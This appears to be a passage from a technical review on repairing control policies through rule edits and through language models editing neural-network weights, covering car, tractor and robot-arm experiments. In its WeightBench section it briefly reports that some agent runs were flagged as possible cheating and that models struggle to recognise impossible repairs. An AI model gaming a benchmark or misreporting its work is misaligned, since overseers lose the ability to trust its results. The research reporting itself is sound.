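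Shindo and colleagues also changed the games, for example by making the monkeys in Kangaroo faster, and let the policies keep learning. The edited policies recovered to 86 to 94 percent of their original scores, while neural policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached 53 to 66 percent. This comparison leaves out the policies edited for score alone, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism tests helped or whether rules are quicker to adapt.

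Correct predictions also don't guarantee that the policy relies on the right information. The mechanism memory could predict the ball's path perfectly while a rule for moving the paddle still uses the enemy's position. A variant like LazyEnemy tests more directly whether the policy depends on that position.

### What the person still has to do

A person can review the closed-cabinet edit in a minute, since it adds one rule and states its purpose. Reviewing a rewritten controller takes much longer, and reading is a poor way to find interactions between rules. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports that language models reviewing code and prompts with 64 rules found an unreachable rule in only 2 or 3 of 10 cases, while simple automatic checks on the rules found every planted structural fault. It makes sense to leave those faults to a program so that the person can concentrate on whether the change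 is right. In the same work, error messages that included the fix also helped the model, raising the number of faulty drafts repaired within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

Choosing the right tests probably matters more than reading the edits. The wet-road rule that disabled the car's brakes would pass a protected set with only dry roads. A badly chosen set can also block a good repair. Sending the Seaquest submarine up with its divers may lower the game score, so a verifier that protects the score could reject the rule that serves the actual goal. Someone has to decide what the policy is for, and the language model can't settle that from the logs. Cao and colleagues warn that the verifier covers only the situations in its test sets, and they call for human review before any real-world use.

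The most recent edit is easy to undo. Kintsugi and the system by Shindo and colleagues both keep earlier versions, so a person can restore one. Removing a single older edit is harder, because later ones may rely on it. For example, the ALFWorld rules for heating food presumably need the first round's rules for picking it up and putting it away.

*Local Edits, Global Ripples* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such dependencies in policies written as instructions to a language model. An edit to the instructions for using tools also changed how the agent identified resources and checked its work. Another edit helped on its own but did harm once earlier edits were in place. The paper's system therefore tests each edit on top of those already accepted. Plain instructions are about as readable as a policy can be, but nobody can predict which situations a changed sentence will affect. With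 rules and an executor like Kintsugi's, a person can at least trace an edit's immediate effect.

### After many machine edits

Kintsugi's ALFWorld policy has only 13 added rules, so it doesn't show what a policy looks like after hundreds of edits. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated editing in ordinary software by having coding agents extend their own programs in several stages. Redundant or duplicated code increased in 75.5 percent of the runs. In 77 percent, more of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that of 473 programs from public repositories. Instructing the agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow its decline.

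Control policies are usually smaller than these programs, and newer models may write cleaner code. But the same habits would make a policy harder to repair, because anyone correcting a duplicated formula would have to update every copy.

Programs written by language models can also lack reasons for what they do. In the OSWorld programs that Suh and colleagues built with GPT-5.6 Terra, 99.9 percent of the steps that could change something on the computer had no comment explaining them. The researchers later had another model add comments, which they needed for a safety check. Such comments can help a reader, but the model infers the reasons from the finished code, so they may not be the reasons an earlier model made the change. Kintsugi saves the reason for an edit along with the failed run that prompted it, which gives the next person better evidence of why the edit was made.

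Kintsugi's acceptance rule also discourages simplification, while still allowing additions. An edit that merges two duplicate rules without changing behaviour improves neither M_F nor H_F, so the verifier rejects it unless the smoothness measure happens to reward it. Few of the cuts in XCON's 1980 rewrite would have passed this test, whereas Ringer and Tokio's non-inferiority test would accept any cut that did no measurable harm. A system could alternate between the two tests, using Kintsugi's for repairs and the non-inferiority test for simplification.

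## Editing the weights of small neural controllers

When a neural controller misbehaves, engineers usually change how it is trained instead of editing its weights directly. They can change the reward, as Delfosse and colleagues did for the kangaroo, add examples of the right action in states where the controller failed, or retrain it from scratch, for instance with one of its inputs removed. In each case, an optimiser determines which weights change.

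The three-unit braking network from earlier brakes at a distance of max(0, v) + 2·max(0, v − 10) + 2·max(0, v − 20), which is 25 m at 15 m/s. Suppose an engineer wants 30 m at that speed and adds it as a training example. Gradient training changes each weight in proportion to its unit's output, and at 15 m/s the three outputs are 15, 5 and 0. A step just large enough to correct the error raises the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1.

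| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance before | After raising the middle weight by hand | After one training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 m | 5 m | 6.5 m |
| 10 | 10 m | 10 m | 13 m |
| 15 | 25 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| 25 | 65 m | 80 m | 74 m |

The first weight changes most only because its unit has the largest output, and the car now brakes earlier at every speed. The engineer could add the old distances as further examples, and training would produce a compromise. A larger network can produce a much better one, but the engineer still doesn't choose where the side effects occur and has to look for them afterwards.

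Retraining can also take a lot of simulation. The tractor-steering network Oksanen worked with has only 253 weights, but training it took 20 million steps of 0.05 seconds, or about eleven and a half days of simulated driving. A network trained this way suits one machine, so it is usually retrained for a tractor whose steering reacts more slowly.

### Weight-space programming

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported a different approach in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave a neural network's weights to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and asked it to explain what the network does, repair it, or write a working one from scratch. They did not allow Astra to write training loops, so it had to reason about what each part of the network computes, or should compute, and set the new values accordingly. They call this *weight-space programming*.

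*The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* (Honnibal, 2026) has a table sorting the eight experiments by the kind of access Astra had, which varied widely. Astra read raw weights without any tools in only three, including the repair of a car controller, which is the experiment relevant to this section. In the best-known experiment, Astra repaired a small language model that kept repeating itself, raising its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, but it could run Python and had up to 50 passes through the model on practice problems. Honnibal objects that the report presents two techniques as one, although success with one is no evidence for the other.

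### The car that had to reverse

In one level of Kinetix, a physics game, a car has to get over a red strip to reach a blue box. It can do this only by backing up and then jumping off a ramp. A controller with 171,664 weights, trained with the reinforcement-learning method PPO, failed in all 256 episodes.

Astra received the weights as text and a recording of one failed episode. It had a single attempt and couldn't run code or try out the network. It changed roughly 6,000 weights, about 3.5 percent of the total. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that the edited controller then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true failure rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence.

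To get this right, Astra had to recognise from one failure that the car needed a run-up. The controller also had to distinguish backing up from the run-up, because the car passes the same places in both. For example, it could drive forward if the car is already moving forward or has backed up far enough, and reverse otherwise. Without the first condition, the car would start reversing again as soon as it came back past the turning point, much as the patched braking rule released the brakes halfway through a stop.

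The test covered only a task that the controller had always failed, so there were no successes to lose. The same was true of Kintsugi's first round of edits in ALFWorld. Maier calls the measurement solid but notes that it covers only one task and one edit.

### Writing a rule into neurons

An editor can add a rule to a network without understanding the rest of it. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives the construction for inputs that are whole numbers. Take the rule "if the speed is at least 15 and the gap is at most 40, brake". Two neurons test the speed:

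max(0, v − 14) − max(0, v − 15)

This is 1 when v is 15 or more and 0 when it is 14 or less. Another pair, max(0, 41 − g) − max(0, 40 − g), is 1 when the gap g is 40 or less and 0 when it is 41 or more. A fifth neuron, in the next layer, adds the two results and subtracts 1, so it is 1 only if both conditions hold.

Suppose the network scores every action and takes the one with the highest score, and no other action ever beats "brake" by more than 8 points. If the fifth neuron adds 10 points to "brake" when the rule applies, the car always brakes then. When the rule doesn't apply, the neuron adds nothing and the network acts as before. This edit is as local as a new rule in a decision tree. A real car's speed isn't always a whole number, and between 14 and 15 m/s the rule applies only partly, so its boundary is slightly blurred.

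The construction needs 14 non-zero numbers and five spare neurons. A trained network may have no spare neurons, and overwriting useful ones removes whatever they contributed. The edit can also take many more than 14 changes. If each neuron has 200 incoming and 200 outgoing weights, taking over 15 neurons may mean changing 6,000 weights, most of them to zero. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to how much the policy has changed, because changing one number, such as a bias that favours an action, can alter behaviour in almost every state, while thousands of changed weights may implement a single narrow rule.

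This complicates the comparison in *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), which repeated the car repair under the same conditions with Claude Opus 5.5. The model fixed the controller by changing 387 weights. The paper describes the smaller fix as more targeted and easier to inspect. It is quicker to read, but it is more targeted only if it affects the car's behaviour in fewer situations. Running both repaired controllers from positions where the original drove sensibly would help settle this.

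### Small edits and rebuilt policies

Oksanen also summarises a study from the first half of November in which Lehmann observed that Astra rebuilt the policy when it repaired trained game controllers, whereas Opus 5.5 made small edits. The 6,000 and 387 changes in the car repair fit this pattern. The difference matters to the person who has to approve the repair, because most of what earlier tests established may still hold after a small edit, while a rebuilt policy has to pass all the tests again, as it would after retraining.

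The smallest edits are to networks with few weights. Nusrat and Nusrat asked Opus 5.5, working without tools, to audit and repair clinical decision networks of 433 parameters, and its repairs changed a median of three parameters. A doctor or engineer can look at three numbers one by one, and can work through a network of this size with a spreadsheet. These networks also advise on single decisions, which makes them easier to repair than a controller.

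Larger networks are harder to read. Oksanen reports that Liu and Yang found that Astra could reliably read networks of 353 weights without tools but did worse on networks of 3,457. The car controller is about 50 times larger than the 3,457-weight networks. Astra may well have repaired it without understanding most of it, since writing an override only requires identifying the inputs, the outputs and some neurons to repurpose.

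### The tractor

Oksanen's tractor is a harder test because an edit has to work in a feedback loop with delays, and eventually on a real machine. The network had learned to steer a simulated tractor whose wheels began to respond 0.2 seconds after a command, then approached the commanded angle with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. The research tractor has a delay of 0.45 seconds and a time constant of 0.75 seconds. At 1 m/s, it travels about 1.2 m before its wheels have mostly responded, compared with 0.4 m for the simulated tractor. A controller that doesn't allow for this lag keeps correcting an error that its earlier commands are already removing, which makes the tractor weave.

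Two language models, Astra and Claude Fable, received the tractor's equations, the meaning of the network's inputs and outputs, and some control theory. They had 25 simulated evaluations but could not run code. Oksanen told them what the controller should achieve but never which way to change a weight.

Both models repaired the network in a single session, one by editing the existing weights and the other by replacing the controller. Both also wrote working controllers into a network whose weights were all zero, where an evolution strategy (a search that tries random changes and keeps the better ones) found none. Without simulated feedback or the control theory, Fable's repairs worked only occasionally, so being able to try an edit probably mattered a lot.

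On the real tractor, all the controllers written by language models steered without anyone intervening. Their errors were of the same order as those of *pure pursuit*, a classic steering rule with one adjustable number, the distance to look ahead. Gradient training gave more accurate steering but needed far more simulation. The language models' result is respectable for 25 evaluations, though an engineer who didn't need to keep the network could have used pure pursuit from the start. Each repair was a single session, and Oksanen developed the prompt during those sessions, so the success rate on a new machine is unknown.

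### Checking an edited network

A verifier can check a small network's behaviour as well as a tree's. Gross had two language models write controllers for three simulated tasks and used Storm, a *probabilistic model checker*, to evaluate them. Storm computes the probability that a requirement holds, given a model of the task and the controller's action in every reachable state. A typical requirement is that a robot avoids collisions until it reaches its goal, with a probability of at least 0.99. Simulation could only estimate that probability from a sample of runs.

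In all 18 runs, the first controller already had the best possible probability of success. The pipeline also includes two kinds of repair, which conflicted in one run. The language model corrected a transporter's controller using a list of states and their optimal actions, which raised the controller's agreement with the list to 98.4 percent. But the correction broke a safety requirement about keeping fuel in reserve. Storm detected the violation, and the language model fixed it in one more round.

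Agreement with a list gives every state equal weight, as does DAgger's count of disagreements with an oracle. If the list had 500 states, 98.4 percent agreement would leave eight wrong actions, and a single wrong action where the transporter has to refuel could ruin every run.

Storm's result, like the proof for the braking rule, holds only for its model of the task. The method also relies on enumerating states, so it suits a transporter on a grid better than a tractor with continuous speeds and angles. For the tractor, Oksanen used a linear approximation of the whole control loop.

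Another kind of check accepts an edit only if it raises a score. *Unilateral Adoption of LLM-Written Policy Weights* (Hsu and Yen, 2026) applied one to simulated drones that provide mobile coverage for different operators. A language model rewrote one drone's weights at a time, and the drone kept the new weights only if its own score rose by at least 1 percent. With five drones, the process stopped after 70 attempts and 23 accepted edits, and the average score rose from 84.7 to 105.9. One drone finished with a lower score than it started with, because the other drones' edits lowered its score by more than its own edits raised it. An acceptance test that measures only the edited controller can't detect such a loss.

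### WeightBench

Most of these studies used one or a few networks. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, set 42 tasks on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters, including game controllers and language models. The system limits how often an agent may run a network and watches for hidden training. Its score for a repair is

S = G · e^(−2.23D) · (1 − 0.1u) · (1 − 0.1c)

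G is the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieves, D is the loss of performance on other tests, u is the size of the edit relative to its budget, and c is the share of the computing budget used. The size of an edit is the smaller of two measures, the fraction of weights changed and the fraction of a matrix's *rank*. The second measure is useful because an edit can change every number in a matrix and still do something simple, such as removing a single direction from its output.

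The table gives the average scores.

| Task | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a network | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repair a network | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Write a network from zero | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Recognise an impossible repair | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
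| Compress a network | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

The strongest models were much better at writing networks than at repairing them, partly because the repair tasks include language models, where no agent came close to what gradient training could achieve. The average repair score therefore understates how well the models might repair a small controller. The scores are also lower bounds, because runs that the system flagged as possible cheating (11 of Opus's 77) count as zero until someone reviews them.

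The poor scores for recognising impossible repairs are more worrying for practical use. Marasini and colleagues mixed repairs that a network could support with others that needed knowledge it had never learned, and the three Claude models did no better than guessing at telling them apart. An engineer therefore can't rely on such a model to report that no repair exists.

The formula also penalizes side effects only lightly. A complete repair that lowers performance elsewhere by 10 percent can score 0.80, while a partial repair that achieves three-quarters of the improvement with no damage scores at most 0.75. Few people would accept that ranking for a car's brakes, though it might suit a chatbot.

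### What the critics dispute

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a skilled researcher could have done all of this. His best example is the experiment in which Astra named the game a network had learned to play. The inputs were grid cells with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and Goedecke used three lines of Python to make a heat map of the cells that mattered most to each network. In the Breakout map, the player's cells form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. He also notes that people can already turn a simple program into network weights by hand.

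This is a good argument against calling the results superhuman. It is a weaker argument that they don't matter for repair, because few people who operate a controller have such a researcher available. Goedecke also doesn't work through the car repair, where naming the game would not have been enough. His heat map shows that a person with simple tools can learn a lot about a small network, as long as the inputs have meaningful names. The same was true of INTERPRETER's programs.

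He also argues that ordinary training remains the best way to change weights, just as programmers edit source code and compile it instead of altering the machine code. For controllers, Oksanen's results partly support him, since gradient-trained controllers steered more accurately. But the training needed far more simulation, and it can't start until someone has expressed the correction as a reward or data.

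Maier considers the evidence strong for the car repair and the networks written from zero, which were each tested in hundreds or thousands of games, but weak for the recognition experiments, which rest on three or four correct answers. He praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing every prompt, reply and evaluation, which made this assessment possible.

Maier is more critical of what the networks Astra wrote demonstrate. In a small version of Breakout, Astra's network scored 517 points, while one trained with PPO for 500 million steps scored 25. In Seaquest, Astra's network scored 53 and the PPO network scored 89. According to the report, Astra first designed a program, such as "compute where the ball will land and move the paddle there", and then converted it into weights. Maier points out that the obvious comparison, with the same program written as ordinary code, is missing.

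If a readable program exists, a person could keep it and edit it directly, and converting it into weights makes later repairs harder. Conversion may still be worthwhile if the machine accepts only a network, or if the program is one correction to a trained controller whose other skills nobody can write down. Oksanen also found that the written controllers were a good starting point for gradient training.

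### Who can read the edit

A person can learn very little about a repair from the changed weights alone, because no single weight has a meaning of its own. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 2x) and feeds into an action with weight 3 has exactly the same effect as one that computes max(0, x) and feeds in with weight 6. Two repairs with different weights can therefore produce identical behaviour. To understand a repair, a reader needs to know what the changed neurons do together.

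Networks that a language model writes from scratch are often easier to follow because they have a design. Oksanen describes the tractor networks as sparse, with a classical structure in which one stage feeds the next. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 write code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for recognising handwritten digits. The result resembled a hand-built program from the 1990s, with line detectors feeding into drawn templates of each digit, and a person could follow its development step by step. Edits to a trained network are harder to follow because the new parts have to work alongside thousands of weights that nobody designed.

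The language model's reasoning isn't always helpful. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) repeated the game-naming experiment with a much smaller model. The model named three games correctly, but Willison found its reasoning "almost incomprehensible". Maier treats Astra's accounts of its reasoning as weaker evidence because they are self-reports. A model could make a good edit and still describe it wrongly, just as GPT-4 misdescribed parts of INSIGHT's policy.

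An explanation is more useful if someone can check it against the network. Oksanen did this for the tractor by calculating how strongly each network responds to being off the path. The results matched the control laws the language models had stated. Gross asks the language model to list sample states with the intended action for each, then runs the network on them. A person can read such a list without looking at the weights, and can keep it as a test for later edits. For the car, one could restore the old values of only the weights that supposedly make it back up. If the explanation is right, the car should go back to driving at the strip without a run-up.

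Even well-explained edits may become hard to follow as they accumulate. In the braking example, the override adds 10 points to "brake". If "brake" could already lead "coast" by up to 8 points, a later editor who wants the car to coast in some of those states has to add more than 18 points to "coast". The sizes of the overrides determine which one takes precedence, as order does in a list of rules. A person can see the order of a list on the page, but would have to work out the precedence of overrides in a file of weights from the numbers, unless each editor left a record.

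## Editing the weights of large robot policies

*Vision-language-action* policies, which steer robot arms from camera images and a written instruction, have billions of weights, compared with 171,664 in the car controller that Astra repaired. One of them, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, became a common test case for weight editing in November 2026. Its vision-language model turns the images and instruction into internal features, which its action expert uses to produce the next stretch of arm and gripper commands. The network is too large for a language model to read at once, so an editor has to find the fault by running the policy and then calculate an edit.

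### A cube dropped on the way to the bowl

Abbas and Seraj (2026), in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, used a version of π0.5 with 3.35 billion weights that had not been trained on their tasks. In simulation, they told it to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", and it succeeded in 9 of 64 episodes. It nearly always went for the cube first, lifted it a few centimetres and dropped it well short of the bowl. When the cube did reach the bowl first, the episode succeeded about seven times in nine, so the robot could do the task.

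To locate the fault, they took 21 recorded moments at which the policy let go too early and reran those decisions with the same images, arm position and random noise, changing only the instruction. The policy still let go in all 21 cases when they renamed the cube, but in only one to three when they moved "in the bowl" next to the cube's name. It had apparently applied "in the bowl" only to the banana, leaving the cube without a destination. With the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl", the same weights succeeded in 22 of 32 episodes, compared with 3 of 32 for the original wording.

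### Copying the effect of a clearer wording

The repair makes the network process the original instruction as it would the explicit one. Abbas and Seraj call the method *closed-form instruction distillation*. "Closed-form" means that a formula gives the new weights without training.

Each layer of the vision-language model adds something to a running description of the scene and the instruction. A weight matrix W turns the layer's 16,384 internal values into the 2,048 numbers that it adds. In each of the first 17 layers, the edit adds to W the update

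ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V.

- K has 72 rows, called keys. Each key is the input that reaches W at one position under the original instruction, averaged over six of the recorded releases. Of the 72 positions, 32 are patches of the camera images and 40 are parts of the prompt that both wordings share.
- V has 72 matching rows, called values. Each value is what the layer adds at that position under the explicit instruction minus what it adds under the original.
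- λ is a small number that keeps the update from becoming huge when some keys are nearly alike, and I is the identity matrix.
- The ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and the ⁻¹ inverts the matrix in brackets, which corrects for overlap between keys.

With a single key k and value v, the edited layer gives any input x the extra output

(x·k)/(k·k + λ) · v.

If x equals k, the extra output is almost exactly v, so the layer now adds what it would have added under the explicit wording. Suppose k is (3, 4), v is 10 and λ is negligible. The input (3, 4) gets an extra 10, and (4, −3), which is at right angles to k, gets nothing. The input (3, 0) partly resembles k and gets 3.6. The edit therefore acts on every input in proportion to its resemblance to the recorded ones, without the sharp boundary that a test in a decision tree has, and nobody can list the affected situations in advance.

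An edit that used only the 40 prompt positions left 8 to 15 of the 21 releases, depending on its strength, while one that also used the 32 image patches removed them all. Abbas and Seraj's working hypothesis is that the network mixes the instruction into its image features, which the action expert then uses to determine whether the robot keeps holding.

### Results on new starting positions

The edit removed all 21 early releases in replay and left 28 correct decisions unchanged. Abbas and Seraj then froze the edit and tested it on starting positions they had not used while building it. Each row of the table compares two policies on the same starting positions.

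| Change | Task | Unedited policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled edit | cube, then banana | 27/128 | 106/128 |
| Random edit of the same size | cube, then banana | 13/64 | 9/64 |
| Explicit wording, no edit | cube, then banana | 13/64 | 57/64 |
| Distilled edit | pick up the eyeglasses | 22/64 | 44/64 |
| Distilled edit | put the cube left of the bowl | 8/64 | 36/64 |

On its own task, the distilled edit fixed 81 episodes and broke 2. The random edit shows that changing the weights by the same amount isn't enough to produce this improvement.

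The explicit wording worked at least as well as editing the weights. Anyone who can change the instruction before it reaches the robot could therefore write a rule that replaces the ambiguous wording with the explicit one. People can read such a rule, and it doesn't change any other instruction. Abbas and Seraj acknowledge that their method helps when the instruction can't be changed.

The weight edit, though, unexpectedly helped with the eyeglasses, where the rewriting rule would not have. It also helped the robot put the cube to the left of the bowl but not to the right, where the robot failed all 32 times with or without the edit. Abbas and Seraj suggest that the edit strengthens the link between the object in the gripper and its destination, but they have not tested this. An edit with unexpected benefits could also do unexpected harm. They found no significant harm on the other 13 tasks,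 but on five of those the unedited policy succeeded at most 3 times in 32, so its success rate had little room to fall.

The location of the edit also mattered. The unedited policy succeeded on five of 64 new starts. Editing the vision-language model raised this to 55, while the same correction raised it to 20 in the action expert and reduced it to zero in the final output layer. The output-layer edit pushed the gripper towards closing almost as strongly while the robot approached the banana as when it was about to drop the cube. In 94 percent of episodes with this edit, the gripper closed in the first batch of commands, before the arm had reached anything. Correcting the misreading where it arises avoids this side effect.

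Abbas and Seraj released a tool that uses a rule to select the faulty decisions, builds the edit and checks it in replay. A person still has to supply the clearer wording. On the same task with new starting conditions, the tool's edit raised the number of successes from 8 to 36 out of 64 attempts.

### What 0.16 percent measures

A smaller version of the edit uses only the image patches and only nine layers. It raised successes from 19 to 102 out of 128. When both versions ran on the same 64 starts, the full edit succeeded 55 times and the smaller one 41 times. Abbas and Seraj give the smaller edit's size as 0.16 percent of the policy's parameter count. This refers to the space needed to store the edit, not the share of weights it changes.

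Each edited matrix has 16,384 × 2,048 entries, or about 33.6 million. One column of 16,384 numbers and one row of 2,048 are enough to specify a change to all of them, because multiplying every number in the column by every number in the row fills the whole matrix. The smaller edit needs at most 32 such pairs in each layer, so its size is

32 × (16,384 + 2,048) × 9 ≈ 5.3 million numbers,

which is 0.16 percent of 3.35 billion. Once someone multiplies the pairs out and adds them to the network, about 248 million stored values change, or 7.4 percent of the total. For the full edit, the two figures are 0.67 and 13.4 percent.

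The storage figure is useful to anyone who wants to distribute the edit or save it so they can remove it later. As with the car controller, the number of changed values is a poor predictor of the effect on behaviour. The random edit altered 15 percent of the values but barely changed the success rate.

### The noise floor

In this simulator, the same weights can give different results even from the same scene with the same random seed, which makes policies harder to compare. When the same policy was rerun unchanged, about a third of the paired episodes switched between success and failure. On the task of putting butter on a box of raisins, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes, then in 8 of the same 16 when rerun. Abbas and Seraj suspect small variations in the graphics-card simulation, which can grow because the policy issues several commands before each new observation.

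They therefore compare the number of episodes an edit fixes with the number it breaks. If an edit does nothing, a changed outcome is equally likely to be a fix or a break, so the two counts should be about equal. A result of 81 fixed and 2 broken is practically impossible by chance.

If a share q of pairs flips, the smallest change in the success rate that n pairs can detect with 80 percent probability is about

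2.8 × √(q/n).

With q at 0.3, the smallest detectable loss is 27 percentage points with 32 pairs, 19 with 64, 14 with 128 and 10 with 256. Detecting a loss of 5 points would take about 940 pairs. A repair that causes a new failure in one in 20 episodes would therefore pass most of the tests that robot researchers run.

A change to gripper behaviour that Abbas and Seraj had found promising gave no net gain in a larger test. In a companion study, making the gripper close more readily had raised stacking success from 23 to 36 of 64. They then made the same shift by changing a single weight in the network and tested it on seven tasks. The original and edited policies each succeeded in 117 of 240 episodes, with the edit fixing 37 episodes and breaking 37 others. The noise between runs also rules out an acceptance test like Kintsugi's, which rejects any loss on the protected set, because an unchanged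 policy would fail it nearly half the time.

### Seven editors working blind

Abbas and Seraj tested whether a language model could discover such a repair on its own by giving seven Claude Opus sessions one task each. No session had access to the others' work or to the distilled edit. Each could evaluate two candidate edits in simulation and then submit one of them or the unedited policy.

| Task | What goes wrong | Submission | Successes in 64 new episodes |
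|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, then banana | misread instruction | edit | 11 → 27 |
| Eyeglasses | lifts them too little | edit | 18 → 27, within noise |
| Mustard into the left bin | bottle slips | edit | 8 → 11, within noise |
| Cube left of the bowl | cube lands behind the bowl | no edit | – |
| Stack three cubes | gripper closes on air | no edit | – |
| Stack yellow on red | arm goes for a lookalike | no edit | – |
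| Flat box | box is too wide for the gripper | no edit | – |

Like Abbas and Seraj, the successful editor traced the early release to the wording, but it repaired the problem differently, by changing 1,024 values in the output layer. The change takes effect only in states resembling an early release.

Abbas and Seraj's other edits failed on several of these tasks too. In the lookalike task, the arm often went for a Rubik's cube with a yellow face. The vision-language model clearly distinguished the two objects, but the action expert made little use of the difference. Three edits that amplified this difference scored 21 of 64, compared with 28 for the unedited policy. They also suppressed the arm's useful tendency to back away from the wrong cube after touching it. The flat box fits the gripper only if the wrist turns. The best of ten edits brought the wrist to a workable angle in all 16 episodes,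 up from 9, but the robot never picked up the box. The mustard bottle slips when gripped by its cap. Nothing in the recorded decisions predicted which grasps would hold, so there was no decision to correct.

The six failures are weaker evidence against editing than they appear. The distilled edit, built for the cube and the banana, clearly improved both the eyeglasses task and the cube-left-of-the-bowl task, so a useful edit existed for those two tasks and the editors didn't find it. The eyeglasses editor may even have succeeded, since it gained 14 points and 64 pairs are too few to reliably detect a gain that small.

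### Sixty-five rows of a dictionary

Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?*, repaired a different kind of misreading. Their copy of π0.5 had been trained on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and could turn on a stove, but when the instruction was "activate the cooking appliances heat source", it picked up a plate.

The network first looks up every token of the instruction in a table with 257,152 rows of 2,048 numbers, one row per token. GPT-6 Astra changed 65 of those rows. It moved each towards the row of a token that the policy already handled well, using

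new row = (1 − α) × old row + α × target row.

At α = 1 the new row is a copy of the target, and at α = 0.5 it is halfway between the original row and the target. For ambiguous tokens, the target was an average of several rows. For example, Astra moved "dairy" only partly towards "cheese".

On 765 reworded instructions that Astra had not seen, the success rate rose from 86.3 to 92.0 percent. Among the 335 that contained an edited token, it rose from 74.3 to 87.5 percent, as 48 episodes changed from failure to success and 4 from success to failure. None of the other 430 outcomes changed. Two further sessions, started from scratch and with 18 and 20 rows edited, also improved the policy.

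Like a change to one branch of a tree, the edit affects only the inputs that reach it. If an instruction contains no edited token, the network never uses an edited row, so the same images and noise produce the same actions. Zhang and colleagues could confirm this with 430 unchanged outcomes because their simulator is far more repeatable than Abbas and Seraj's. The guarantee doesn't cover new sentences that contain an edited token. Two of the four broken episodes involved descriptions of food containers and overhead storage, whose words may each be familiar even though the whole sentence leads to the wrong task.

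A person can also read this edit, because it amounts to a list of 65 tokens with their targets and strengths. Most of the benefit came from that list. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each row with its target, the success rate was about 90.5 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from the rate with Astra's more careful blend. Moving the same rows equally far in random directions gave 85.2 percent. They did not compare the edit with rewriting the instructions, which might have worked as well.

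They also ran 13 sessions on other problems, such as changed camera views, new object positions and recovery after dropping something. Astra chose not to keep an edit in 12 of them, and the one edit it kept brought no significant gain. In one recovery session, 141 of 178 failed episodes contained at least six switches between an open and a closed gripper. Astra found that this switching, which looked like the cause of failure, was no more frequent per step than in successful episodes. The failed episodes had more switches because they lasted longer.

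Astra was cautious here, whereas the language models in WeightBench were poor at recognising impossible repairs. In these sessions, Astra could try its edits in simulation before deciding. Still, at least one of its rejections was doubtful. An edit it declined for one of the 12 problems later raised success from 334 to 359 of 700 new episodes, although that edit had failed an earlier check on reworded instructions.

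### Robots that get stuck

The other repairs changed how a policy handled language. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) of Siemens addressed physical failures. They looked for tasks in which a simulated two-armed robot running π0.5 repeatedly got stuck in the same position. For example, the gripper would stop a few centimetres above a bell.

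Claude Opus 5.5 searched the action expert's 73,728 neurons for ones that were almost never active and found six. Each repair rewired two such neurons, one for each arm, to respond when the robot is stuck and add a small movement. The bell edit lowers the gripper, and the hammer edit moves the hammer slightly towards the block after a miss. Each edit changes about 6,000 of the 3.35 billion weights. The method resembles Gross's override for small networks, except that Claude had to find a pattern of activity that indicates the robot is stuck.

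| Task | New scenes | Before | After | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 200 | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 |
| Press a bell | 300 | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 |
| Put objects into a basket | 505 | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 |
| Put a can into a pot | 200 | 38% | 41% | – | – |

The change for the can was not statistically significant. Edits for a fifth task, pressing a switch, were not promising enough to test on new scenes. The basket policy had already had extra training on that exact task, so editing can improve a policy even after specialised training.

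Coelho and Solowjow also tested the edits with the sign of the added movement flipped. With the bell edit reversed, hovering failures rose from 4 to 19 in 100 scenes and successes fell from 91 to 64. Reversing the basket edit cut successes from 70 to 34. Random edits of the same size made no consistent difference. The direction of the edits would not have mattered much if they had worked only by jolting a stuck robot into moving.

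The basket edit also acted almost entirely near objects. On recorded inputs, it changed the arm commands at least 180 times as much there as in any other phase. It still broke 37 episodes that had worked before. Some of these failures may be noise, but an edit that acts almost only near objects can still spoil a grasp that would have succeeded.

### Wrong decisions and missing skills

Takehi and colleagues concluded from their language-model experiments that an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability but cannot add the ability itself. Abbas and Seraj propose a similar rule for robots, which is to edit the network if it does the right thing under some input and to train it otherwise. The cube and stove cases fit this rule well, because a different wording was enough to produce the right behaviour.

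*Edits Without Abilities* found the same pattern in a small model that reads documents. Edits cut its character errors on English pages by up to 46 percent, mostly by changing the format of its answers. For Arabic handwriting, which the model could barely read, the editing agent calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred answer would raise the chance of the right token only from 26.9 to 30 percent.

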